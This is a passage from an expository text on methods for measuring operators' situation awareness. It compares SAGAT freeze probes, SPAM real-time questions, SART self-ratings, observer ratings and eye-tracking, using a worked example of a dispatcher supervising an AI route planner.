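An assessor who has listed what the blood dispatcher must know at 14:10 can ask her about it then. But a question takes her attention off the vans, and she can read many of the answers from her screens. Researchers deal with this in two main ways. With the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the late 1980s, the assessor stops a simulation, blanks the displays and asks. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, the assessor asks while the work goes on and leaves the displays on. SAGAT is more popular. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) reports that a Google Scholar search in August 2018 found 1,850 papers that mentioned SAGAT and 367 that mentioned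 SPAM.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley gives detailed rules for SAGAT in her chapter on the technique in Garland and Endsley's volume. For a dispatcher working in a simulator, they come to roughly this:

1. Turn each SA requirement into a probe with one right answer, such as "How old are the planner's traffic data?"
2. Explain every probe to the dispatcher and let her practise. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough.
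3. Draw the freeze times at random. Leave the first three to five minutes alone, so that she can build up a picture of the situation, and keep freezes at least a minute apart.
4. At each freeze, stop everything, including the planner. Blank all the displays, and have the computer save the state of the simulation.
5. Ask a random selection of the probes. She should answer every one, guessing if necessary.
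6. After a fixed time, such as two minutes, restore the displays and resume, whether or not she has finished.
7. Mark each answer right or wrong against the saved state, and count a blank as wrong.
8. Compare the results probe by probe, or level by level.

The timing of the freezes has to be unpredictable. Endsley found that if freezes coincide with particular events, participants notice the pattern and prepare for the freezes. The probes have to vary for a similar reason. If every freeze includes a question about the age of the traffic data, the dispatcher will start checking it, and her score will improve because of the test.

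Random freezes can miss the moment an assessor most wants to measure. The police close the bridge at 14:05 and the van passes its last turn-off at 14:20, so the most important questions apply for only 15 minutes. If the assessor places three freezes at random in a simulated hour, the chance that at least one falls in that window is about 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³). A reasonable compromise is to draw one freeze time at random from within the window and the others from quiet periods, and to run some sessions in which no road closes. The dispatcher then cannot tell from a freeze whether something is wrong. Endsley allows a similar compromise for probes: the assessor may ask a few of them at every freeze, provided that they also ask a random sample of the rest.

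The assessor must also decide how close an answer has to be to the true value to count as correct. Endsley gives the example of accepting a ground speed within 10 miles per hour of the true one. The tolerance should be narrow enough that no accepted answer would lead to a different decision than the true value would. If the van will arrive at 14:57 and the assessor accepts times within five minutes, "15:02" counts as correct, although a dispatcher who believes it thinks the blood will miss its 15:00 deadline.

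The computer can't supply the right answers to some questions about comprehension and projection, so Endsley relies on the judgement of an expert observer who has access to all the information. The scoring is then only as objective as that judgement. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, the 2026 review of reviews, makes the same point about the probes, since experts choose and word them. It adds that probes in published studies may be better than those practitioners write, which would make SAGAT look better than it usually is.

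### How much a score can tell

Suppose the dispatcher answers six probes in each of three freezes and gets 12 of the 18 right, or 67 per cent. A rough 95 per cent interval for a proportion *p* based on *n* answers is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Here the interval runs from 45 to 88 per cent. A dispatcher who usually knows half the answers and one who usually knows five-sixths could both easily get this score.

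Answers within a freeze are usually related, which makes even this interval too narrow. A dispatcher who has missed the closure, for example, will probably also get the route and the arrival time wrong. With *m* probes per freeze and a correlation of *r* between answers in the same freeze, *n* answers carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, the 18 answers are equivalent to nine independent ones, and the interval widens to between 36 and 97 per cent.

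If every probe offers two choices, an operator who knows none of the answers will still get 12 or more out of 18 right by guessing about one time in eight. Asking for a number or offering several options makes such lucky scores less likely.

To narrow the interval to ten points either side, the assessor would need about 85 independent answers. With six probes per freeze, that takes 15 freezes if the answers within a freeze are unrelated, and about 29 if *r* is 0.2. Endsley reports no ill effects from three freezes in 15 minutes, and at that rate 29 freezes would take ten 15-minute sessions. She recommends 30 to 60 answers per probe for each design being compared. Researchers can reach that number by pooling many operators and trials, which works well for deciding between two displays, but an assessor judging one person has far fewer answers to use.

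This is another reason to report the crucial items separately. "At 14:10 she thought the planner knew about the closure" is a fact about one moment, so it needs no confidence interval. It is more useful than a score of 67 per cent, although it doesn't show how often she would make such a mistake.

Probes can also be scored separately for each level of situation awareness. If a dispatcher got all six perception probes right, four of the six comprehension probes and two of the six projection probes, the pattern would suggest that she reads her screens well but does not work out what will happen next. The assessor should investigate further before drawing that conclusion, because two right answers out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent.

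There is also some doubt about whether the answers measure a single thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who do well on some items also do well on the others. Many treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, found values of 0.64 and 0.76 in two SAGAT studies and rated the quality of the evidence as very low. A low alpha would be a serious fault in an intelligence test, but in SAGAT it may just mean that knowing how much fuel a van has and knowing what the planner will do are different things. In that case, the mistake is combining the answers into one score.

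### Separating knowledge from a readiness to say yes

True-or-false probes are quick to answer, but an operator who says "true" to everything will get every true statement right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, corrects for this. The assessor counts *hits* (true statements the operator calls true) separately from *false alarms* (false statements the operator calls true). Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for an operator who cannot tell true statements from false ones. With 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

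Suppose three plant operators judge equal numbers of true and false statements of the form "this reading has changed":

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | 1.90 |
| C | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 1.90 |

B and C have the same percentage correct and the same *d′*, but B misses 40 per cent of the changes, while C accepts as real 40 per cent of the changes that never happened. If the job is to catch faults early, B is more worrying. The assessor can express the difference as a bias score, −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)), which is +0.70 for B, −0.70 for C and zero for A. A has the highest percentage correct despite having the lowest sensitivity, because A is less cautious than B and less credulous than C.

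These figures are also imprecise when they are based on few answers. If A's rates came from ten true and ten false statements, the rough 95 per cent interval for *d′* would run from 0.4 to 2.9. The formula gives no finite value when an operator has no misses or no false alarms, which is common in short tests, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly.

Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe in Garland and Endsley's volume how they used this approach in the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), an adaptation of SAGAT for nuclear power plants. SACRI covers 35 readings, such as the water level in the pressuriser. There are three questions about each reading, on how it has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes, making 105 in total. At each freeze a computer picks 12 of them. Operators choose from answers such as "increase",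 "same" and "decrease", and the assessor compares their choices with the simulator's logs. Because *d′* assumes normal distributions, Collier and Follesø calculated a related measure, A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. Operator A would get 0.875.

The early results were promising. A licensed crew outscored research staff without licences, and scores dropped just after a disturbance, when one would expect people to be catching up. But the samples were tiny, with only six participants in one experiment. The four scoring categories (hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection) also have no place for an operator who reports a rise when the level is falling, which could be the most dangerous mistake.

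The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA) uses true-or-false probes and also asks operators how confident they are in each answer. This helps distinguish a dispatcher who answers wrongly but knows she is guessing from one who is certain of her wrong answer. A dispatcher who is 90 per cent confident on average but right 67 per cent of the time is overconfident by 23 points, and she is unlikely to check the facts she has wrong.

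### Asking while the displays stay on

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tested SPAM on 12 air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. A telephone on the controller's desk rang, and the controller picked it up when ready. The experimenter then read a question with two possible answers, such as which of two named aircraft was lower, and started a timer. The radar screen stayed on and the traffic kept moving. On average, controllers took almost ten seconds to answer the phone and about four more to answer the question.

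Researchers commonly treat the time before the operator accepts a question as a sign of workload, because a busy controller takes longer to pick up the phone. The time from question to answer is the measure of SA. Accuracy also matters, but operators get most answers right because they can see the screen, so the differences between them show up mainly in response times.

SPAM makes more sense on the relational account, which can count knowing where to find something as awareness. Durso and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's call sign. On the state account, it is odd to credit operators with awareness of something they looked up after the assessor asked. If one dispatcher takes three seconds to say how old the planner's data are and another takes 14, the first either knew already or knew exactly where to look, while the second had to search and might not have had time to do so in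 an emergency.

A quick answer still does not show that the operator would have looked without being asked. If someone had asked the Ford driver in San Antonio whether there was a stationary car ahead, he could have glanced up and answered correctly within a second or two. He would have scored well on SPAM, and the question might have prevented the crash. SPAM therefore overestimates the awareness of operators who do not check because nothing prompts them to. If the displays had been blanked, the driver would have had to answer from what he had already noticed.

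Response times have other drawbacks. Some people talk faster than others, so it helps to compare each operator's times with their own on a few neutral questions. Operators can also answer faster by being less careful, so an assessor should report accuracy alongside speed and leave wrong answers out of the average time. Since operators choose when to take a question, SPAM tends to sample their quieter moments. For example, a dispatcher who has lost track of three vans may not take a question until she has worked out where they are.

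Durso and colleagues ran SAGAT with the same 12 controllers, who answered fewer questions correctly with the screen hidden than with it visible. Their procedure differed somewhat from the one Endsley prescribes, because they asked only one question per freeze, at a time an expert had chosen. Each controller answered three questions about the present and three about the future. The researchers classed two or three correct answers out of three as good, a standard that someone guessing between two choices would meet half the time. Their most interesting result is therefore tentative. Controllers who did well on questions about the present tended to leave more work unfinished, while those who did well on questions about the future tended to leave less. If this is right, a total score combines two kinds of answers that are related to unfinished work in opposite ways.

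### Six objections to freezing the task

De Winter and colleagues collected six objections to SAGAT and similar techniques. Some apply to any way of questioning people, while others depend on how one defines SA.

*Memory fades while people answer.* Leo Gugerty found that drivers in a simulator forgot the positions of surrounding cars during the 14 seconds or so they took to report them. But Endsley's pilots could still answer accurately after five or six minutes. Both results may be right, since a car's position in traffic is out of date almost at once, while a pilot has reasons to remember where the enemy is. De Winter and colleagues gave students little reason to remember anything in their experiment. Students who had just watched six moving dials did only slightly better than chance when asked where the pointers had stopped. Assessors can limit the effect of forgetting by asking only a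 few questions per freeze and varying their order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

*People may work differently after a freeze, or because they expect one.* Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. For a third of the missions, she told them there would be no freeze. For the rest, she said there might be one, and half of those had a two-minute freeze. How many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down, and how often they were shot down themselves, did not differ significantly between the three conditions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because six pilots are very few, the analysis treated their 90 missions as independent, and the pilots were shot down slightly more often when they were told there might be a freeze but none came. McGowan and Banbury did find in a 2004 experiment that SAGAT interruptions harmed performance.

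A freeze could also change what people know without changing how well they perform. *Measuring Situation Awareness* says this is still an open question, because a probe can remind people of something or suggest that it matters. A dispatcher who has just answered a question about the age of the planner's data will probably check it when her screens come back. Her later answers about the data, and anything she does about the van, then no longer show what she would have noticed unaided. Running half the sessions without freezes, as Endsley suggests, allows a check for effects on performance but not on awareness, because nobody is asked the questions in those sessions.

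*Answering questions interrupts the task.* A dispatcher who ticks boxes in front of a blank screen has stopped dispatching, and de Winter and colleagues think that her answers reflect her experience of the situation only indirectly. This objection matters most to people who hold the relational account, on which SA exists in the course of the work. A supporter of the state account can reply that she still has her beliefs about the bridge when she turns to a form. Any method that asks her what she believes, even a telephone call, will take her attention off the vans to some extent.

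*People know things they cannot report.* Experienced drivers change gear without thinking, and SAGAT does not measure that kind of knowledge. Endsley had three replies: people can retrieve from long-term memory things they processed automatically, multiple-choice questions make this easier, and people who know questions are coming will remember more. The first two are plausible, though de Winter and colleagues want to see them tested. The third is hard to reconcile with her claim that the fighter pilots were not preparing for the freezes, even unconsciously. If expecting questions improves people's memory of the situation, the test changes what it measures.

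*A few freezes cannot track awareness that changes from minute to minute.* If the dispatcher loses track of a van for two minutes of a 25-minute session, three random freezes have only about a 22 per cent chance of catching it. Random freezes over many sessions still give a fair estimate of average awareness, which is enough for comparing two displays, but they are a poor way to find out when the dispatcher lost track and what happened just before. SPAM has the same weakness. Only a continuous measure avoids it, which is one reason de Winter and colleagues favour eye tracking.

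*Blanking the screens removes something people use to think.* Chiappe and colleagues object that operators are used to getting information from their displays and so don't need to memorize it. De Winter and colleagues cite a planning experiment by Walker and colleagues, which compared voice alone, video and a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the means of communication became richer, so an employer who relied on the scores might choose voice alone. Endsley has since reported that SAGAT scores do not depend on people's working memory ability. That answers the objection that SAGAT is really a memory test, but not the objection from Chiappe and colleagues, because a person with an excellent memory can still sensibly look up an aircraft's height on the screen instead of memorizing it. A partial remedy is to ask about the display during the freeze: "Where would you look to find out how old the traffic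 data are?"

On the whole, these objections weaken the case for a single total score more than the case for SAGAT itself. A wrong answer to a well-chosen question about something the operator had to know without looking is much stronger evidence of poor situation awareness than a low average over facts that were on the screen all along.

### Which method finds the differences?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the methods across 243 studies. She calculated each method's detection rate, the share of studies in which it found a difference in SA that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. She also looked at studies that checked whether the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

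| Method | Detection rate | Studies that found harm to performance or workload |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, used as intended (64 studies) | 94% | None of 11 for SAGAT as a whole |
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% | |
| SPAM | 64% | 6 of 15 |
| Other real-time probes | 73% | Not compared here |

She used "as intended" to mean that the researchers had frozen the simulation, analysed the answers by probe or by level, and had an adequate sample. Some of the other 88 studies had asked questions only at the end, frozen the task just once or twice, or combined all the answers. Given the totals, those 88 studies must have had a detection rate of about 80 per cent. SAGAT therefore seems to find differences more often than SPAM even when it is not used as intended, so her choice of the best SAGAT studies does not explain the gap. Two SAGAT-like methods did less well, but the evidence on them is very limited.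 SACRI found a predicted difference in three studies out of four, and QUASA in four out of six.

These results count strongly in SAGAT's favour, but Endsley invented SAGAT, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity comes from her reviews. It also notes that those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, so the data are not all hers. But Endsley made the judgements in the reviews, including which studies had used SAGAT properly and which differences theory predicted.

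A high detection rate would also be less impressive if SAGAT often found differences that weren't there. A researcher who tests ten independent probes separately, each at the usual 5 per cent level, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if the two displays are equally good. The detection rate does not count such false positives. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley for giving papers full marks for a single significant result when she scored how well SA predicts performance. If she counted detections the same way, analysing answers probe by probe would raise SAGAT's rate whether or not it made SAGAT a better measure. Journals' preference for positive results probably inflates all the rates in the table.

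The comparison of side effects rests on only 26 studies, with harm to performance in none of the 11 that used SAGAT and six of the 15 that used SPAM. If the methods were equally disruptive, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real. But 11 studies are too few to rule out SAGAT causing harm in as many as a quarter of such studies. McGowan and Banbury's result is either missing from the 11 or classified differently, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* mentions a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive. It makes sense that SPAM would interfere more with performance, since it adds a second task, whereas SAGAT stops the first. SAGAT's interruption is much longer, though, and would be intolerable during a real task.

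### Choosing between them

SAGAT is the better choice when the assessor has a simulator that can stop, wants to know what operators have in mind, and has time to collect enough answers. Comparing two versions of the dispatcher's screen is a good example. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) gives similar advice to people who run the final trials before the military fields a new system. If the system is supposed to improve SA, they should use objective measures written for the specific job and compare operators who use the new system with operators who use the old one.

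SAGAT is difficult to use in those trials because they have to be as realistic as possible, and stopping a battle for a questionnaire makes it less realistic. There also isn't always a record of the truth to score the answers against. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 measures for use with military and emergency teams spread over several places. They wanted a method that could test everyone at once, wherever they were, while the work continued. They thought freezing an exercise in the field would be impractical. They concluded that no single existing measure was adequate and recommended combining several.

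*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes a similar problem for people who drive cars remotely. Researchers can pause a simulated drive at any moment, but they can't pause a real car in traffic. They can use SPAM with a real car, but asking a question at a busy junction would be dangerous, and waiting until the driver is ready means measuring awareness on the easy stretches of road.

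Assessors can make questions less disruptive. Endsley suggests that an assessor could, with great caution, question one pilot in flight while the other flies. An assessor can also hide a question in the work. In a simulation, an actor playing a hospital nurse could phone the dispatcher at 14:10 and ask when the blood will arrive. The dispatcher would expect such a call, and her answer would show whether she knew about the bridge. The assessor would have to give separate scores to what she says before and after she checks her screen.

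Another option is to record real work and freeze the recording. Researchers did this in the early 1990s with videotapes from a nuclear control room, which they played to people who had not been there. Endsley warned that people watching may have different SA from people doing the job. The difference may be smaller for supervisors who mostly watch anyway, although someone watching a tape knows that nothing depends on them.

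An assessor who has time for both methods should use them in separate sessions with different events, because a SPAM question about the planner's data would prepare the dispatcher for the questions in a freeze ten minutes later. The freezes should cover what she has to know without being prompted, for example that the planner is about to send the van to a closed bridge. The SPAM questions, which she answers with the screens on, can cover what she only needs to find quickly, such as the phone number of the neighbouring hospital.

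## Using ratings by operators and observers

Asking the blood dispatcher how well she understood the situation is much easier than writing probes, freezing a simulator and working out the right answers. An assessor could also ask an expert who watched her work. Ratings like these cost little and hardly interrupt anyone, and the same form will do for nearly any job. The drawback of asking the dispatcher is that she won't know her understanding is incomplete if she doesn't know a bridge has closed.

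The best-known self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine. He described it in AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*, the proceedings of a 1989 NATO symposium.

### How Taylor derived SART

Taylor wanted the scale to reflect what aircrew associate with SA, so his team interviewed 84 of them in several stages. Test aircrew first described flights in which SA was high or low, and the researchers reduced these to 29 scenarios. In one low-awareness scenario, a pilot rolls to the left, does not realise that the head-up display has frozen, and tries to roll again. The high-awareness scenarios included flying straight and level on autopilot at 20,000 feet, although research on automation now gives reason to expect problems with SA in that situation.

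Next, 15 aircrew saw the scenarios three at a time. They had to name something important for SA that two of the scenarios shared and the third lacked. Psychologists call this the repertory grid technique, and use it to find out how people think about a subject without suggesting answers to them. Each answer, such as "familiar or unfamiliar", became a seven-point scale on which the person rated all 29 scenarios. This produced 44 scales. Many overlapped, so Taylor looked for scales that rose and fell together, settled on ten, and sorted them into three parts:

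- **Demand on attention:** how unstable, complex and variable the situation is
- **Supply of attention:** arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity
- **Understanding:** the quantity and quality of information, and familiarity with the situation

Taylor based this sorting on both the ratings and theories of attention, and it did not fit perfectly. When 43 Tornado crew members rated 12 new scenarios, familiarity was grouped with spare capacity and division of attention instead of with the other two understanding scales. Taylor acknowledged that aircrew had rated only imagined flights, so researchers still had to try the scales on real tasks.

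### Scoring one operator

In Gilson and colleagues' volume, Taylor and his colleague S. J. Selcon proposed combining the three parts as follows:

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

The idea is that an operator will miss things if the situation demands more attention than she can supply, so the formula subtracts the shortfall from her understanding. Taylor and Selcon called the formula an "initial working hypothesis".

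Suppose the dispatcher fills in the ten-item form twice, once after an afternoon of planning routes herself and once after an afternoon of supervising the AI planner. She rates each item from 1 to 7. Taylor (1989), in *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, defines high instability, for example, as a situation that is "highly unstable and likely to change suddenly". The assessor adds up the ratings within each part:

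| Part | Planning by hand | Supervising the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (3 items) | 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Supply (4 items) | 5 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 18 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 18 |
| Understanding (3 items) | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| SART score | 15 − (17 − 18) = 16 | 15 − (9 − 18) = 24 |

Her score rises from 16 to 24, but she rates her understanding the same both times. The whole gain comes from demand, which fell because the planner was doing the work. Percentages are meaningless on this scale, which runs from −14 to 46 and has no true zero, so a vendor who advertised a 50 per cent improvement in SA would be wrong even about the arithmetic.

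Lower demand may well help operators. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that SA fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in an inspection task where people operated unmanned vehicles. But researchers can only establish such a relationship if their measure of SA does not already include workload. SART subtracts demand when calculating SA, so some of the fall in SART scores would come from the formula.

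The formula works especially badly for people with too little to do. Once the supply of attention exceeds demand, the surplus adds to the score, so a supervisor with little happening on screen and plenty of spare attention can score highly with only moderate understanding. Taylor and Selcon expected SA to break down under both overload and underload, but their formula lowers the score only for overload.

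Taylor's data give another reason to keep the three parts separate. The Tornado crews also rated how much SA each scenario involved. Among pilots, this overall rating correlated 0.42 with understanding, but only 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply. Among navigators, it correlated with all three. An assessor who reports the parts separately can say that the planner made the dispatcher's afternoon less demanding without claiming that the dispatcher knew more about what was going on.

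### Do self-ratings agree with probe scores?

Endsley objected, in the same AGARD volume as Taylor's paper, that a pilot "may think he has perfect SA" while an enemy aircraft is on his tail. She added that ratings collected after a mission are likely to depend on its outcome, whether that was due to good SA or good luck. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking for ratings before anyone knows the outcome. Taylor suggested that pilots could rate the three parts aloud during a flight as low, medium or high.

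Endsley later compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM scores in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some studies had found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most had found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings mainly reflect people's confidence and workload. She cited studies in which self-rated SA correlated with confidence and SART scores correlated with scores on a standard workload questionnaire. The link with workload is unsurprising, since three of SART's ten items are about demand.

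The lack of significant correlations is weaker evidence than it seems, because random error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them. If the true correlation were 0.5 and each measure had a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.3 (0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6)). A study with 20 participants would need a correlation of about 0.44 for statistical significance, so most such studies would find no significant correlation even if people had some insight into their own SA. Random error is a less likely explanation for the results of one study that used QUASA, which combines probes with confidence ratings. In that study, SART scores correlated positively with participants' confidence and negatively with their accuracy.

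### Plotting confidence against accuracy

Given these results, self-ratings are a poor substitute for probes but useful alongside them. *Skilled and Unaware*, by Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues, treats probes as a measure of what people actually know about a situation and self-ratings as a measure of what they think they know. It proposes that the two together affect how well a team performs.

When people supervise automation, high confidence with low accuracy is the combination to worry about. A dispatcher who is wrongly certain that the planner has allowed for the closed bridge has no reason to check, so this mismatch is a sign that she may be relying on the planner too much.

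To look for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the assessor asks the operator after each probe, "How sure are you, as a percentage?" The assessor then groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the percentage correct in each group on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration, where, for example, 90 per cent of the answers the operator is 90 per cent sure of are correct. Points below the line indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

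It helps to plot questions about the automation separately. Suppose the dispatcher gives 50 answers over several sessions:

| Questions about | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Position on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vans and roads | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% | On the line |
| Vans and roads | 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% | On the line |
| The planner | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% | On the line |
| The planner | 90% | 10 of 20 | 50% | 40 points below |

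When she is nearly certain about the planner, she is right only half the time. Even with only 20 answers, the rough 95 per cent interval for her accuracy runs from 28 to 72 per cent, well below her confidence of 90 per cent. Pooling all 50 answers would have given an average confidence of 78 per cent and an accuracy of 62 per cent. She would have looked mildly overconfident about everything, even though she judges her knowledge of the vans and roads very well. The separate points suggest a more specific remedy, which is to teach her what the planner does not take into account or show it on her screen.

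Overconfidence does not prove overreliance, because the operator might feel sure about the planner and still habitually check it. People also tend to seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Before attributing her overconfidence to the planner, the assessor should make sure that the questions about it are not harder than the others.

A SART rating cannot be plotted on this graph, because "five out of seven" does not correspond to any percentage of right answers. An assessor who has only SART ratings and probe scores can still rank operators on each measure and look for those near the top for self-rated understanding but near the bottom for accuracy.

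### What an observer can see

An expert observer can know about the closed bridge when the dispatcher does not, which avoids the main problem with self-ratings. Observers usually rate specific behaviours on a fixed scale. US Army researchers used one such scale, the Situation Awareness Behavioural Rating Scale (SABARS), in infantry exercises. Its items include whether a platoon leader asks subordinates for information. Bell and Waag (1997) applied observer ratings to air combat in *Using Observer Ratings to Assess Situational Awareness in Tactical Air Environments*.

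In medicine, SA is usually one category in a broader scale of non-technical skills, alongside others such as teamwork and decision-making. Two such scales are Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) and Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS). An observer using ANTS looks for signs that the anaesthetist is gathering information, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

There is little evidence that such ratings reflect what people know. In one study of 14 people in an infantry setting, SABARS ratings correlated with SAGAT scores. That is encouraging, but 14 people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the observed correlation were 0.55, for example, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.84.

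Observers also have trouble agreeing about SA. *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises a review of scales for emergency care, which found that observers using ANTS agreed least on SA. Those using NOTSS agreed well on some categories but poorly on SA.

This is probably because awareness shows less in people's behaviour than other skills do. An observer can hear a surgeon ask a colleague for help, but an anaesthetist who glances at a monitor and does nothing may have seen that all is well, misread the screen, or been thinking about something else. Observers have to guess, and their guesses can easily depend on how the operation is going or on their general impression of the person. People who supervise automation are even harder to rate because they do so little that an observer can see.

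An assessor should therefore have at least two observers rate independently, and report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose two observers each watch the same 20 clips of the dispatcher and call her awareness "adequate" or "poor". Both say "adequate" for 15 clips and "poor" for one. They disagree about the other four, with each of them saying "poor" for two. They agree on 80 per cent of all the clips, but on only one of the five that at least one of them rated "poor". Each said "adequate" for 17 of the 20 clips, and two people who gave that answer at random equally often would agree on about 74.5 per cent (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

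Observers should find it easier to agree on a narrower question, such as whether the dispatcher opened the planner's data panel before 14:20. The answers are good evidence of what she did and are useful in a debriefing, but they are weaker evidence of what she knew, because she could open the panel without noticing the time of the last update.

### Training software to imitate the observer

Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, tried to automate the observer's job. They used videos of college students without medical training giving drone-delivered naloxone nasal spray to a mannequin standing in for an overdose victim. They hope that a drone could eventually assess a bystander's awareness and adapt its instructions.

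The researchers cut 11 videos into 110 clips, and two experts rated the student's perception, comprehension and projection in each clip from 1 to 5. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from the student's position and posture, and from where the student was relative to the patient, the drone and an instructor. With situation awareness sorted into three classes, the model chose the right class 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the best of the existing video models they tried.

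The model was counted as right when it matched the experts, and nobody asked the students what they knew. Chang and colleagues do not report how often the two experts agreed, so it is hard to say how much better than 63 per cent any model could do. The dataset is also effectively smaller than its 92,917 labelled frames, because the researchers interpolated the labels between the experts' ratings.

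Another problem with their scoring is that the researchers assumed each level requires the one below it. A student whom the experts rated low on perception but high on comprehension and projection therefore goes into the bottom class. Endsley has called this assumption a misreading of her model. A bystander might miss several visual cues and still understand that the patient needs naloxone.

Rough ratings may be good enough for a drone that only has to decide whether to repeat an instruction, since an unnecessary repetition wastes only a few seconds. They would be a poor basis for deciding whether someone is fit to supervise an automated system, because a person can look attentive on video and still be wrong about what the system will do next.

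## Reading awareness from eye movements and body signals

Eye trackers and body sensors can record an operator for a whole shift without anyone asking the operator questions. Researchers judge situation awareness (SA) from these recordings in two ways.

One way to use these signals is as a stand-in for probe scores. Researchers record people's eyes, heart or brain activity while they work, stop the task now and then to ask SAGAT questions, and look for patterns that go with good answers. If the patterns are reliable enough, researchers can later drop the questions. The other way is to compare where people look with what is happening. For example, an assessor could check whether the blood dispatcher looked at the age of the planner's traffic data before 14:20. This suits the relational account, in which SA lies in the fit between operator and environment.

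Comparing eye movements with events matters because the same movements can be a good or a bad sign. A driver whose eyes move constantly may be checking many hazards or missing the only one. De Winter and colleagues therefore think that systems that track only blinks, eyelids or gaze direction may indicate something about awareness, but little about awareness of the situation.

### Watching six dials

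De Winter and colleagues tested their approach on data from an experiment with 86 university students. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, whose pointers moved at different speeds. A dashed line on each dial marked a threshold, and the students pressed the space bar whenever any pointer crossed its line. After each video the screen went blank, and they drew on paper where the pointers had stopped.

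The researchers gave each student three scores:

- **Detection:** the share of crossings for which the student pressed the key within half a second, before or after
- **Visual sampling**, their measure of SA: the share of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within the same half second either side
- **Freeze probe:** the share of the 42 pointers that the student drew on the correct side of the threshold

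Suppose one student's record includes these five crossings:

| Crossing | When the student looked at that dial | Counts as a look? | Pressed the key in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial A, at 10.0 seconds | 9.8 to 10.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dial C, at 14.0 seconds | 12.6 to 13.2 | No | Yes |
| Dial B, at 17.0 seconds | 17.3 to 17.9 | Yes | No |
| Dial F, at 21.0 seconds | Never | No | No |
| Dial A, at 25.0 seconds | 24.9 to 25.4 | Yes | Yes |

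The student scores 60 per cent (three out of five) for both visual sampling and detection, although the student looks without pressing for one of dials B and C and presses without looking for the other.

The real data were similar. Students detected 61 per cent of the crossings they looked at and 28 per cent of those they did not, which gives a correlation of 0.31 between looking and detecting at a single crossing. Across students, the correlation between the two scores was 0.78, because each student had about 600 crossings and much of the luck in individual cases averaged out. The score is therefore much better at ranking people than at showing whether somebody noticed a particular event. The researchers accept that the error rates may be too high to give operators real-time feedback.

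Freeze-probe scores correlated only 0.20 with detection, but this figure understates how well the probes work. The average score was 58 per cent, and guessing would give 50. With 42 two-way answers, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points between students, and the actual figure was 8.6. Most of the differences between students were therefore probably luck, and correcting for this would raise the correlation to roughly 0.4. The researchers also concede that people would probably remember more in a job that meant something to them.

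### What a glance is worth

The students failed to respond to 39 per cent of the crossings they looked at. Some may have noticed and pressed too late, but people also look straight at things without seeing them, and *looked but failed to see* is a recognised kind of road crash. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) warns that gaze records do not show whether drivers processed what was in view, because their attention may have been elsewhere.

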